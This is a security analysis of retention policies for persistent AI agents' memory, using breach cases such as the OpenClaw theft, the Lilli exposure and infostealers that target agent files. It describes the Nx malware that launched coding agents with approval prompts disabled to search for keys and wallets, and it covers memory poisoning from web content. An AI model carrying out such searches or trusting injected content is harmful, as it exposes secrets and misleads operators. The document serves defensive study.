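# Memory retention policies for persistent AI agents as a security and privacy control

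## What does a persistent agent remember, and what is a retention policy?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to pursue a goal. It splits a task into steps, calls tools such as databases, web services and command lines, reads the results and chooses the next step. This is roughly the definition in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. The AEPD adds that language models have no memory of their own, so developers have to build it as a separate component. This memory lets an agent carry a user's preferences, the layout of a company network or the fix for last month's outage from one session into the next. A retention policy is the set of rules on what may enter that memory, how long it stays, who may retrieve it and how to erase it.

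Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. It differs from the context window, which is the text a model can read at one moment, including the request, recent messages and tool output. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the window as volatile working memory that vanishes when the call to the model ends. A bigger window helps recall within a session, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out, but nothing in it carries over to the next session automatically.

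Ding and colleagues offer a test for whether a system counts as persistent. The agent must keep its identity across restarts, it must own lasting records that it can change, and it must be able to use those records in later actions. So an agent that wakes once a day and works from saved notes passes, while one that runs around the clock and wipes itself between requests fails. Notes that the agent never reads back don't count either. (They are inert for the agent, anyway. A thief could still read them.)

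### How memories get written

Most memory products follow the same loop. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe it for systems such as mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers attach to agents:

1. New messages arrive.
2. The software searches the store for related memories. It does this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together.
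3. A language model reads the new messages, a few recent ones and the retrieved memories, and writes new memories: extracted facts, corrections to older facts, or a summary of the session.
4. The software computes an embedding for each new memory and adds it to the index.
5. Later searches bring these memories back into new prompts, where they affect the agent's answer and also the next round of writing.

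*Memory-augmented agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the reading half of the loop. The agent receives an input, fetches the recent history, queries long-term memory for past decisions and preferences, and passes all of it to the model. The input can be an automatic alert instead of a message from a person, so an agent can go through the whole loop overnight with nobody watching.

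Because of the last step in the list, the model writes new memories partly from old ones. Suppose a user tells an assistant her new door code, an example from Ameur and colleagues. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact about the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. These three records, which all come from one user message, are derived memories, meaning text that the system made from earlier records.

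Ameur and colleagues also counted how much text of this kind builds up. To create a realistic store for testing LinEra, their scheme for making memories unreadable by destroying encryption keys, they replayed five very long two-person conversations from LoCoMo, a public benchmark. The conversations had 128 sessions and 2,795 turns in total. After each session, a small open model received the three most similar earlier memories and wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 derived memories, about one for every three turns. A larger model wrote 2,229 memories from the 5,953 turns in all ten of the benchmark's conversations, nearly the same rate. Changing how much text the model processed at a time made more difference. On two of the conversations, the small model wrote 300 memories when it summarized whole sessions and 557 when it worked through four turns at a time.

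They conclude from this that the model wrote most of what the store holds. That is right if the store keeps only extracted memories, but if it also keeps the raw turns, the 967 make up about a quarter of its entries. Either way, no user typed the 967 entries, so a rule that covers only what users submit would miss them.

Commercial agents for IT operations work the same way. One is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent reviews each conversation after 30 minutes of inactivity and stores the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and the steps that didn't. It also writes notes during the conversation whenever it finds a tricky configuration or a hidden dependency. AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories* describes Amazon's counterpart, which has a separate learning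 agent that runs once a day over recent investigations.

### Four kinds of content

Researchers mostly sort memory by its form. The AEPD uses a common scheme with semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past events and procedural memory for the rules of a task. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) divides memory into lasting facts about a user or environment and procedures learned from earlier runs. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses "factual memory" to cover past events, information about users and the state of the outside environment. These schemes suit people who build memory systems, but they suit a retention policy less well because they class both a user's favorite airline and the address of a payroll server as facts, even though leaking them would cause very different harm. For a retention policy, sorting entries by whom they expose and what they let a reader do is more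 useful.

The most familiar kind of agent memory is facts about people. AWS gives a harmless example in which a customer names a preferred shoe brand and the agent suggests it in a later conversation. Task history records what someone asked for, what the agent did and how it turned out.

Environment knowledge is what the agent has learned about the systems and organization it works in, such as hosts, permissions, procedures and known weaknesses. The files that Azure SRE Agent keeps mostly hold this kind of knowledge, with one on components and how they connect, one on deployment and one on authentication. In one example from Microsoft, the agent itself extracted the insight that a named front-end resource has public network access switched off and that this caused an error.

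Learned procedures are reusable ways of doing a task. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines procedural memory as complex action sequences abstracted into reusable patterns. It also describes a recent move toward storing these patterns as "skills", which are readable files that people can inspect and pass from one agent to another.

A single memory entry can belong to more than one of these categories. In Microsoft's *Team onboarding for Azure SRE Agent*, the agent interviews its new team and saves the on-call rotation and the escalation path. This is environment knowledge, but it is also personal data if it includes names. Ding and colleagues treat credentials as a separate type of state because a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. Unlike a server map, a working token gives access to anyone who reads it.

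### The lifecycle and the four levers

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases. A retention policy has four controls (admission, time limit, access and erasure), and each acts at a different point in the memory's life.

| Phase | What happens | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent commits content from instructions, summaries, observations or other agents | Admission |
| Store | The software indexes, compresses, merges and evicts entries | Time limit |
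| Retrieve | A search brings entries back into the context window | Access |
| Execute | Retrieved entries shape the agent's plans and tool calls | None |
| Share | Entries pass to other agents, other users or a common store | Access |
| Forget | Operators remove entries or restore an earlier state | Erasure |

A retention policy offers no control during the execute phase because the memory is already in the model's context. At that point, a separate control protects the organization by limiting which actions the agent may take.

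Vendors already use all four levers, but unevenly. On admission, Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* tells users not to store secrets, credentials, API keys or sensitive data in any memory component, because the whole team shares the memories and the system indexes them for search. Users may still record where a secret is kept. One of Microsoft's examples of a good note records that production certificates are in Key Vault, the company's storage service for secrets. But the rule instructs only users, and much of the stored memory comes from the agent.

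Time limits vary a lot. AWS keeps a store of the causes of past alarms and deletes an entry after two weeks without an update. Lens, which makes software for managing computer clusters, deletes entries older than 30 days if their importance score is below 3 and keeps everything else indefinitely. Microsoft promises that facts a user saves in Azure SRE Agent stay available "forever".

Microsoft lets every user of the agent see those saved facts. Amazon has moved toward finer control. AWS's *Document history* records that since August 2026 customers can attach a chosen set of memory stores to a custom agent, which can then read from and write to them. Both companies accept deletion requests in ordinary language. The Microsoft command finds the saved memory closest in meaning to the user's description, displays it and deletes it. AWS's example is a request to delete a memory about an old database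 connection string. Such strings often contain a password, so these stores can end up holding passwords.

A policy must also specify which stores it covers. The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory from its activity logs, which it calls "shadow memory". When one agent serves several purposes, its language model's logs can collect prompts and inferences from all of them, sometimes on an outside provider's servers. An operator could set a strict time limit on the working memory and still keep the same facts in a log for years.

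Researchers have studied the end of the memory lifecycle less than its beginning. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found high coverage of writing and retrieval throughout the years they compared. Over those years, the share of works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback (returning a store to an earlier state) rose from 12% to 46%, but the share covering rollback stayed under 10%.

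### An example with six memories

Take an invented agent that handles IT operations for a mid-sized company. After a few months its store contains, among much else, these six entries:

- A service account token, a string that lets software log in without a person. An engineer pasted it into the chat during an outage.
- A map of the billing servers, which the agent drew up while exploring the network.
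- A note that nobody monitors the backups at weekends, from the summary of an incident one Sunday.
- An engineer's medical appointment, which came up when she asked to swap an on-call shift.
- The fix for a certificate failure that recurs every few weeks.
- A claim that a certain software update is safe to install without review. The agent copied it from a web page while looking up an error message.

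The write loop could plausibly produce each of these entries on an ordinary day, without any decision to store something dangerous. The token, the map and the backup note are environment knowledge, the appointment is a fact about a person, and the fix is a learned procedure. The web claim is hard to classify by content because what matters is its source. Once the agent has saved it as plain text, it may look just like something an engineer said. For Lin and colleagues, the central security question of the write phase is whether untrusted outside content can enter memory as if the user had endorsed it.

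### Three aims that can conflict

A retention policy for this agent has three aims. It should limit what an intruder could steal, especially the token, the map and the backup note. It should keep false content out, or at least stop it from lasting. And it should handle personal data lawfully, which may rule out keeping the medical appointment even if no one breaks in.

An agent's memory can come to hold false content without an attacker. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, a user stated a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's stored notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

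One deletion often serves several aims, but those aims can conflict over the records that an organization needs to find and repair bad memories. To trace the web claim, an operator needs to know which page it came from, when the agent saved it and which later memories drew on it. To undo the damage, the operator needs snapshots of the store from before that date. All of this gives an intruder more material, and an old snapshot may still contain the appointment after the engineer has had it erased. Lin and colleagues note this conflict between restoration and erasure, and would require any rollback to reapply the deletions and access changes made since the snapshot. This controls what the agent sees after the repair, but the snapshot itself still needs its own time limit and erasure rule. Deletion can also conflict with the law, since some rules require organizations to keep records.

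Filtering can also remove useful information. In one study that Lin and colleagues review, penalizing content from untrusted sources restored the accuracy of an agent's answers, but a strong enough penalty also excluded legitimate evidence from those sources. A rule that blocks every web claim would block the correct ones too, and the certificate fix may have begun as one of those.

An agent that stored nothing would meet all three aims perfectly, but it would have to diagnose the same certificate failure from scratch every few weeks. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the agent to remain useful. Before testing, the evaluator chooses tasks that depend on memory and sets a minimum score, which must be higher than the same agent achieves with its memory switched off. A policy is acceptable only if the agent still reaches that minimum under the policy.

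## What does an intruder gain from an agent's memory?

Only one of the six entries in the hypothetical IT agent's store, the service account token, would give an intruder access to anything. The map of the billing servers and the note that nobody watches the weekend backups would save the intruder work. Someone who has just broken into a company network usually knows little about it and has to find out which machines matter, which accounts can reach them and who might notice.

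### Learning a target's layout

ATT&CK, the American nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' methods, divides intruders' information gathering into two stages. Reconnaissance comes before the break-in and includes scanning a target's machines for known flaws and gathering details about its hosts. Discovery comes after the break-in, when intruders study the system and the internal network before deciding how to act. According to ATT&CK, they often do this with the operating system's own tools.

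MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Information Repositories* (2018) is a category that fits agent memory more closely. It covers theft from places where staff store and share knowledge, such as wikis, SharePoint sites, code repositories and Slack. Intruders look there for network diagrams, system documentation, procedures, work schedules, test credentials and links to shared drives. An IT agent that has worked for a few months will have recorded much of this information. MITRE does not include agent memory among its example repositories, but its recommended defenses include two that a retention policy can apply, published rules on what staff may store and automatic deletion of data that nobody needs any more.

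An agent's store differs from a wiki in one way that helps a thief. People spread what they know over hundreds of pages, many of them out of date, while the agent has already boiled its experience down to short entries. (Some of those entries will be wrong, so a thief who trusts the store can go astray too.)

### What intruders took from internal documents

Intruders were stealing this kind of material long before agents wrote any of it. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes how a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis. In one case the group copied files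 from a server, including diagrams and documentation for industrial control systems, relays and switchgear.

Before a break-in, Volt Typhoon also studied the target's network layout, security measures, typical user behavior and key IT staff. CISA thinks this may be why the group sometimes avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when an unusual login could set off an alert. The invented agent's backup note contains similar information, because it gives the hours when activity is least likely to draw attention.

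At a water utility, the group reached a server next to the control equipment and listed the sessions saved in PuTTY, a common program for connecting to remote machines. These potentially gave it a way into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The program had saved the list for an administrator's convenience, and presumably nobody had meant it as documentation. An agent accumulates much of its information about a network in the same way.

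Scattered Spider, a criminal group that steals data from large companies for extortion, often gets in by phoning their help desks. Once inside, the group searches for SharePoint sites, backups, documentation about stored credentials, and instructions for logging in to the company's VPN, according to CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025). Microsoft's example of a good memory entry, a note that production certificates are in Key Vault, is a small piece of documentation about stored credentials. Storing the note is far safer than storing a certificate, but an intruder who reads it still learns where the certificates are.

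The phone calls depend on inside knowledge as well. Callers find out which steps the help desk requires for a password reset, collect the details they need about a particular employee, and then ask for the reset. An agent that had stored the reset procedure, the on-call rotation and an engineer's medical appointment could supply much of this from one place. Even the appointment, though not technical, would make a caller who claims to be that engineer more convincing.

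Members of the group also read Slack, Teams and email to find out whether anyone has noticed them, and CISA reports that they frequently join the calls where defenders plan their response. An operations agent that writes up every investigation, as Azure SRE Agent does, would hold similar information in a more organized form.

### How much time and noise a map saves

Searching an unfamiliar network leaves traces. CISA cites an industry observation that Volt Typhoon's operators adjusted and repeated some commands several times, apparently as experiments. Each repeat gives a monitoring system another event to record. Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026) lists bulk document searches by an unknown application among the behaviors that trigger many alerts. MITRE ATT&CK recommends watching for accounts that suddenly list large numbers of files or download them in bursts.

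Copying a memory file may avoid most of this, because it takes one read of a file that the agent opens all day. Few defenders watch that file. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of the files that agents leave on a computer, reports that security teams understand and monitor these files less well than browser profiles and command histories. Even when they contain no passwords, agent files can reveal a user's active projects, trust relationships and possible paths into connected systems. Defenders could start monitoring them more closely, so this part of the advantage may not last.

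Rubín estimates in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that a transcript from a coding assistant could show an attacker the structure of the code, its known problems, the security tools in use and the people on the project, which would otherwise take days to find out. That seems plausible, but it is a judgment by a researcher at a company that sells security software. Nobody appears to have measured how much time such a transcript saves an intruder.

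Discovery is also getting faster, which weakens the argument about time, since a stolen map saves little time if an intruder can learn the network in minutes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet provider to an AI-driven attack platform. The intruders were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and they planted backdoors on three neighboring servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft could not determine how the operator and the AI split the work.

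A stolen note with the right names could have made these intruders less noticeable by sparing them some failed logins, which are relatively easy for a defender to spot. They repeatedly changed accounts, service names and routing settings after such failures. They also reused discovery results from one task to the next, so they were in effect keeping their own knowledge of the environment.

An agent's notes may also record facts that no scan can detect. A scan can find a backup server, but it can't show that nobody checks that server on Sundays. An intruder with live access might learn this by watching for a few weeks, or by reading the agent's notes on the first day.

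Stolen information does go out of date. Volt Typhoon returned to some victims to steal their account databases again, and in one case it probably took copies from three domain controllers (the servers that manage a network's accounts) over four years. CISA interprets this as a way to keep the group's credentials current. Entries in a copied memory store would also go out of date, but at different speeds. A token may expire within hours, while the layout of a billing system can stay the same for years.

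### The OpenClaw theft

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen a personal AI agent's files from an infected computer. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines and often connect to email and other services. The malware was an infostealer, which copies passwords, login cookies and other valuable files and sends them to its operator.

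This infostealer took the agent's folder while searching the disk for certain file types and folder names, and it wasn't built to target OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer available since 2018. CISA lists Vidar among the malware used by Scattered Spider, a group that breaks into large companies.

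The theft covered several files of very different kinds:

| File | What it held | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | An email address, the location of the agent's working folder and a gateway token | Connect to the agent from elsewhere if its network port is open, or pose as the victim's software when contacting the gateway |
| device.json | The device's public and private cryptographic keys | Sign messages as the victim's device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services |
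| soul.md | The agent's operating principles and limits | Learn how the agent behaves and how much it may do |
| AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | Memory files, whose contents Hudson Rock did not describe | Depends on what the agent had written there |

The condition on the gateway token matters less than it might seem. The Hacker News cites an analysis by SecurityScorecard, another security company, that found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. It is not publicly known whether this victim's installation was one of them.

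Hudson Rock has stronger evidence about the token, the keys and the text of soul.md, all of which it examined, than about the memory files. It saw that the malware had taken the memory files, and it inferred their contents from an instruction in soul.md to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organizing and learning. It concluded that the files "likely contain" daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events. That is a fair guess about a busy agent, but the instruction doesn't establish what this agent had learned, and a new installation could have had almost nothing in its memory.

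Hudson Rock also ran the stolen files through its own AI system, which assessed how an attacker might combine them to take over the victim's digital identity. The company did not report that anyone had used the token, the keys or the memories.

The case does show that the two kinds of stolen data differ in whether the victim can undo the damage. A victim who learns of the theft can cancel the token and replace the keys, which makes the stolen copies useless. A victim has no similar remedy for a stolen diary, or for a stolen description of a company's network unless the company is willing to rebuild the network. For such entries, the only protection that still works after a theft is never having stored them, or having deleted them beforehand.

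### The Lilli exposure

A company's central AI platform can hold far more data than a single laptop. The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, a chat and document search tool, for its more than 43,000 employees. On February 28, 2026, an autonomous hacking agent from CodeWall, a security startup, got into Lilli's production database. The agent started with only a domain name and had full read and write access within two hours, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing.

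The weakness was an old one. Lilli's programming interface had more than 200 entry points, of which 22 required no login, and one of those passed unchecked text into database commands. CodeWall lists what it could then reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, in plain text, on subjects such as strategy, client work and mergers
- 57,000 user accounts, 384,000 AI assistants and 94,000 workspaces
- the names of 728,000 files
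- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searched, with details of where the originals were stored
- individual employees' search histories, which revealed what they were working on
- 95 sets of instructions and settings for the AI models

The list describes what CodeWall could reach, since it says it looked only at what it needed to confirm each flaw. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) gives no figures. The firm says it fixed the problem within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, because McKinsey's statement concerns actual access to client data, and the only live data CodeWall specifically mentions receiving is an employee identifier. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had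 read and amended the blog post before it was published, which lends the figures some support.

Accounts differ on whether the files themselves were exposed. CodeWall says anyone who knew where to look could download them through direct links. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". No public evidence settles this. The file names alone could still help an intruder, since they can reveal a client or a planned deal.

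Lilli's database was mostly a chat history and a document index, so it was only partly agent memory in the strict sense, but it shows how much such a store can accumulate. CodeWall puts Lilli's traffic at more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, with one stored answer per prompt, the database's 46.5 million messages would have taken almost four years to accumulate, and McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. Either the traffic was heavier or the system saved several messages per prompt. In both cases, there is little sign that old conversations were being removed.

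The access also allowed changes to the database, which held Lilli's standing instructions. An attacker could have rewritten them and changed the answers that consultants received, though CodeWall did not. The same risk applies to any agent whose memories an intruder can edit, because a false entry would affect sessions long after the intruder had left.

### An attack that needed no memory

In August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of several packages of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. According to Kaspersky, when a developer installed one of these versions, its code checked whether the machine had a coding agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it did, the code started that agent with its approval prompts switched off and told it to look for cryptocurrency wallets, settings files and access keys. The malware then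 posted the results in public code repositories. Over several waves, the attack exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organizations.

A retention policy for agent memory would have done little here. The secrets were in ordinary files on the developers' disks, and the attackers used the agent for its permissions and its ability to search. The relevant defense is to limit what an agent may do without approval.

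However, Kaspersky notes that the agents sometimes refused the attackers' request, and that the malware had to wait while an agent worked, which could take a long time and generated a lot of intermediate output. Copying a stored memory file takes moments and involves no model that might refuse. If an agent has already searched the machine during its normal work and saved the results, malware can skip the search that the Nx attackers had to run.

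### Infostealers that collect agent files and sort them

The malware collected OpenClaw's files by accident. Hudson Rock predicted at the time that malware authors would soon add features for targeting agents, and by the summer they had. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes malware sold by subscription, with a module that takes stored data from eight AI and developer tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. For several of these tools, the module targets the local database of sessions and workspaces.

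Rubín, who leads a threat research team at Gen, found similar additions in many other families. Over three months, Gen's software detected Amatera and Remus, two infostealers that collect agent data, among tens of thousands of its users. Some users may have been counted twice, and a detection usually means that the software caught the malware, so these figures don't measure successful thefts. Another family, CallbackBeaver, added Cursor and Claude to its targets, and Gen saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. Adding an agent can be very easy because many infostealers fetch their list of targets from a server. The operator can add a folder to that list and start collecting from computers that are already infected.

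Most of these thieves seem to want logins first. New versions of the Aoki infostealer take credential and session files from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to research by the security company Symantec, reported in October in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026). Symantec's researchers compare a stolen AI key to payment card data, because a thief can resell it or run up usage on the victim's account. Prompt histories and project notes are often stored near the credentials, and some infostealers take them at the same time.

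Language models make it practical for a thief with thousands of stolen archives to search victims' chat histories, which until recently were rarely worth reading. VerKo (2026), in *Стилеры подключили ИИ*, reported on October 1 that criminals were using AI to work out a victim's profession, interests and likely value. A month later, Sims (2026), in *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims*, described Volta-Autodoxer, malware that researchers at Cisco Talos had analyzed. It gathers passwords, cookies, payment cards and cloud keys, then assembles a profile with the victim's home address, employer and estimated birth year. It uses the stolen logins to search the victim's email for shopping receipts that confirm the address. A commercial language model then writes up the results, and the operators rank victims by how profitable they look.

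Sims does not list agent memory among Volta-Autodoxer's sources, so automatic sorting of stolen agent memory is still a prediction. It needs no new technology, however, because a model that can find an address in years of receipts can also find a host name in a year of session summaries. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a memory store's length and untidiness to deter a thief.

Encrypting memories instead of deleting them helps less than one might expect against an infostealer, because the malware runs on the victim's computer under the victim's account. If the agent's software unlocks its database automatically for any program the user runs, or stores the key in a nearby folder, the malware may be able to read the memories as easily as the agent does. Rubín concludes that storing less and limiting how long credentials work matter as much as encrypting the file.

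### Has stolen memory guided an intrusion?

No public report appears to confirm an intrusion in which stolen agent memory guided the intruder's next steps. There is separate evidence that intruders look for and use internal documentation, and that infostealers take agents' files.

The closest case is in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The attacker was running a copy of Claude's agent software that had belonged to a software developer, and had other stolen copies in archives. Researchers concluded that the attacker routinely took over other people's agent installations. The stolen copies provided working tools and possibly the owners' old sessions, but there is no report that anything in those sessions led the attacker to a victim.

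The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that intruders don't use stolen memory. Investigators can find traces of the theft on the victim's machine, but the thief reads the files elsewhere, so investigators would normally need the attacker's own computer to see the memory in use. Even after years of incident response to Volt Typhoon, the agencies had to infer why the group wanted the diagrams.

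In the Help Net Security case, the owner of a server that the attacker had taken over found the intrusion, downloaded the attacker's whole working folder and passed it on. Because the agents ran on that server, the researchers recovered complete session logs, with the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the model's reasoning. Cisco Talos has used what other attackers' AI tools left behind to judge how skilled those attackers were and what they were trying to build. An intruder could get a similarly detailed picture from the records that a company's agent retains.

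## Would shorter retention have limited past breaches?

Deleting a memory early protects it only if it would otherwise still have been in the store when an intruder arrived. It also helps less if the intruder could have learned the same thing elsewhere. Public reports on stolen agent data, including those on the OpenClaw theft, are too thin to test either point. Regulators and companies have published far more about breaches of ordinary systems, and five of those breaches allow a rough test:

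1. What had the organization kept?
2. How old was it, and did anyone still need it?
3. Would a plausible time limit have removed it before the intruder arrived?
4. What could the intruder have done anyway?

A time limit is plausible if a contract, the organization's own policy or a business need would have justified it even without knowledge of the coming breach. Without this condition, the test is too easy to pass, because a one-day limit would have prevented almost any theft of old data.

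### Free Mobile's former subscribers

In October 2024 an attacker broke into the systems of Free Mobile and Free, two related French telecom companies, and reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including some IBANs (international bank account numbers). According to *Data breach* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the companies had weak login checks for remote workers and ineffective detection of unusual behavior. Free Mobile also had no process for keeping only the former subscribers' data it needed for accounting and deleting the rest. In January 2026 the CNIL fined Free Mobile €27 million, partly for this failure, and Free €15 million.

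*CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile And Free For Various Breaches Of The GDPR* (Bossi Malafosse, 2026), a lawyer's account of the decisions, reports that the CNIL found data on more than 15 million contracts that had ended over five years earlier. Of these, 3 million had ended over ten years earlier.

The published figures don't show that a five-year limit would have spared most of the victims. The 24 million contracts belong to both companies, while the CNIL counted the 15 million old contracts at Free Mobile during an inspection after the breach. Neither account gives the number of old contracts that the attacker reached. Five years may also be too short, because Free Mobile now keeps the data that its accounting obligations require for ten years. A ten-year limit would have removed about 3 million contracts completely. For the other 12 million or so, proper sorting would have left only the accounting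 data.

The attacker could still have reached every current subscriber's data under any retention limit. Some of the old data would also have been useful, since people often keep the same bank account for decades.

### The copy that Mobius kept

Mobius Solutions, an Israeli marketing company that trades as Optimove, analyzed user data for the music service Deezer until December 1, 2020. The trade publication PPC Land gives the dates from the decision by CNIL, France's data protection regulator. In April 2019, Mobius employees copied Deezer's data to a system outside the live service. The copy was still there when the breach began on October 31, 2022, 23 months after the contract ended. The breach affected more than 46 million users, according to CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), and the data included dates of birth and listening habits. CNIL fined Mobius €1 million.

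In this case, a time limit could have removed all the data about Deezer's users that the intruder took. Mobius would not have needed hindsight to set the limit, because it already had a duty to delete the data when the contract ended. The intruder might still have found other customers' data, which was held in the same environment.

However, Mobius said that three employees had made the copy without its knowledge. The CNIL still held the company responsible. If Mobius's account is true, an automatic deletion rule on the main database could have run on schedule in December 2020 and left the copy untouched. A rule on an agent's main memory store could likewise miss a duplicate that an operator made to test a new model and then forgot.

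Mobius deleted the copy on October 1, 2023, almost a year after the breach and months after the data went on sale online.

### Blackbaud's backups

Blackbaud provides fundraising and administrative software to more than 45,000 organizations, including charities, schools and healthcare providers. On February 7, 2020, an intruder used one customer's login to enter its systems, then moved into other customers' databases. The company noticed only on May 20, when an engineer saw a suspicious login on a backup server. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Complaint*, the stolen files covered millions of people and included Social Security numbers, bank details and reasons for medical visits.

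Blackbaud's backups contained complete, unencrypted customer records, even for organizations that had stopped using its services. The FTC alleges that the company kept some data for years longer than necessary, including data from organizations that were only potential customers. Blackbaud had retention policies but did not enforce them.

In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the FTC alleges that Blackbaud's practice of keeping backups indefinitely exposed additional people whose data "would not have otherwise been impacted", but it doesn't say how many. The case was settled, and Blackbaud neither admits nor denies the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The order, which FTC (2024) announced as final in May, gave Blackbaud 90 days to delete backups it no longer needed and to publish a schedule with a set time for deleting the rest.

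Retention limits could have reduced the breach's impact but not prevented it. Deleting old backups does not stop someone with a valid customer login, and the intruder would still have found the current records. The FTC therefore overstates the value of retention limits when it argues that access reviews, stronger logins or reasonable retention would each probably have prevented the breach or at least reduced its impact.

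After the theft, Blackbaud paid the intruder 24 Bitcoin, then worth about $235,000, for a promise to destroy the stolen files. It has never been able to confirm that the intruder did so.

Blackbaud's customers could enter Social Security and bank account numbers in fields meant for other things, and the company did not encrypt those fields. Agent memory is mostly free text, so a rule that relies on sensitive data being in the expected place would miss even more of it.

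### Okta's diagnostic files

Okta makes software that manages employee logins for other companies. When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The recording can include a session token, which keeps a user logged in and lets anyone who copies it act as that user without a password.

According to the company's account, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers between September 28 and October 17, 2023, and used tokens from those files to take over sessions at five of them. The intruder got in through a service account that could view and update support cases. Its password had most likely leaked from an employee's personal Google account, where the browser had saved it.

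On October 2, an Okta support agent asked an administrator at BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the five customers, for a HAR file. Within 30 minutes of the upload, the intruder was using the token in the file, according to the company's timeline (BeyondTrust, 2023). BeyondTrust's rules blocked the intruder from the administration console, but the token still worked on Okta's API. The intruder used it to create an account with a name like those of existing service accounts, which BeyondTrust's staff disabled before anyone could use it.

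No realistic time limit would have helped here. The file was less than half an hour old and the support case was still open, so even a rule to delete files when a case closes would have left it in place. The other customers' files also came from recent support cases, according to Bradbury (2023) in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that an employee at Cloudflare, another of the five, had recently opened a ticket containing a session token.

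Removing the token before the upload would have worked. SecurityWeek reports that Okta recommends doing this with all credentials and session tokens, which is a form of admission control. The advice has the same weakness as Microsoft's rule for its Azure SRE Agent, because it relies on customers remembering it while they are busy with a technical problem. Software at the receiving end could remove tokens automatically.

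Okta and BeyondTrust also looked for ways to make a stolen token less useful. BeyondTrust recommends shorter sessions, although a one-hour session would still have been long enough for this intruder. Okta introduced a check that makes administrators log in again if their network changes, which should stop most thieves who use a token from their own computers.

The intruder could still have read the support files without any tokens. The intruder also took a list of support users. The Record reported that the only contact information for 99.6% of the people on it was a name and an email address, but Okta warned that an attacker could use these for phishing. A time limit on inactive accounts might have shortened that list a little.

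### Microsoft's signing key

The oldest secret in these cases was a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so a thief with the key could forge tokens for other people's accounts. In May and June 2023, the group Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used the key to read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that examined major incidents for the US government. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the group use it to open business accounts too.

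Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and they stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about aging keys.

If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have stopped working two years before the attack, no matter how the group had obtained it. Setting an expiry date on a secret is therefore a stronger control than limiting how long a copy of it is stored.

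Even so, retiring this one key might not have stopped the attack. Microsoft believes the theft was probably connected to the same group's earlier intrusion into its network, between April and August 2021, though it has no direct evidence. By then a replacement key would have been in use, and the group might have stolen that one instead. The 2016 key was supposed to last about five years, and a replacement with the same lifespan would still have worked in 2023. Frequent key replacement would have given much better protection than retiring a single key. Microsoft also saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes as soon as the key was disabled.

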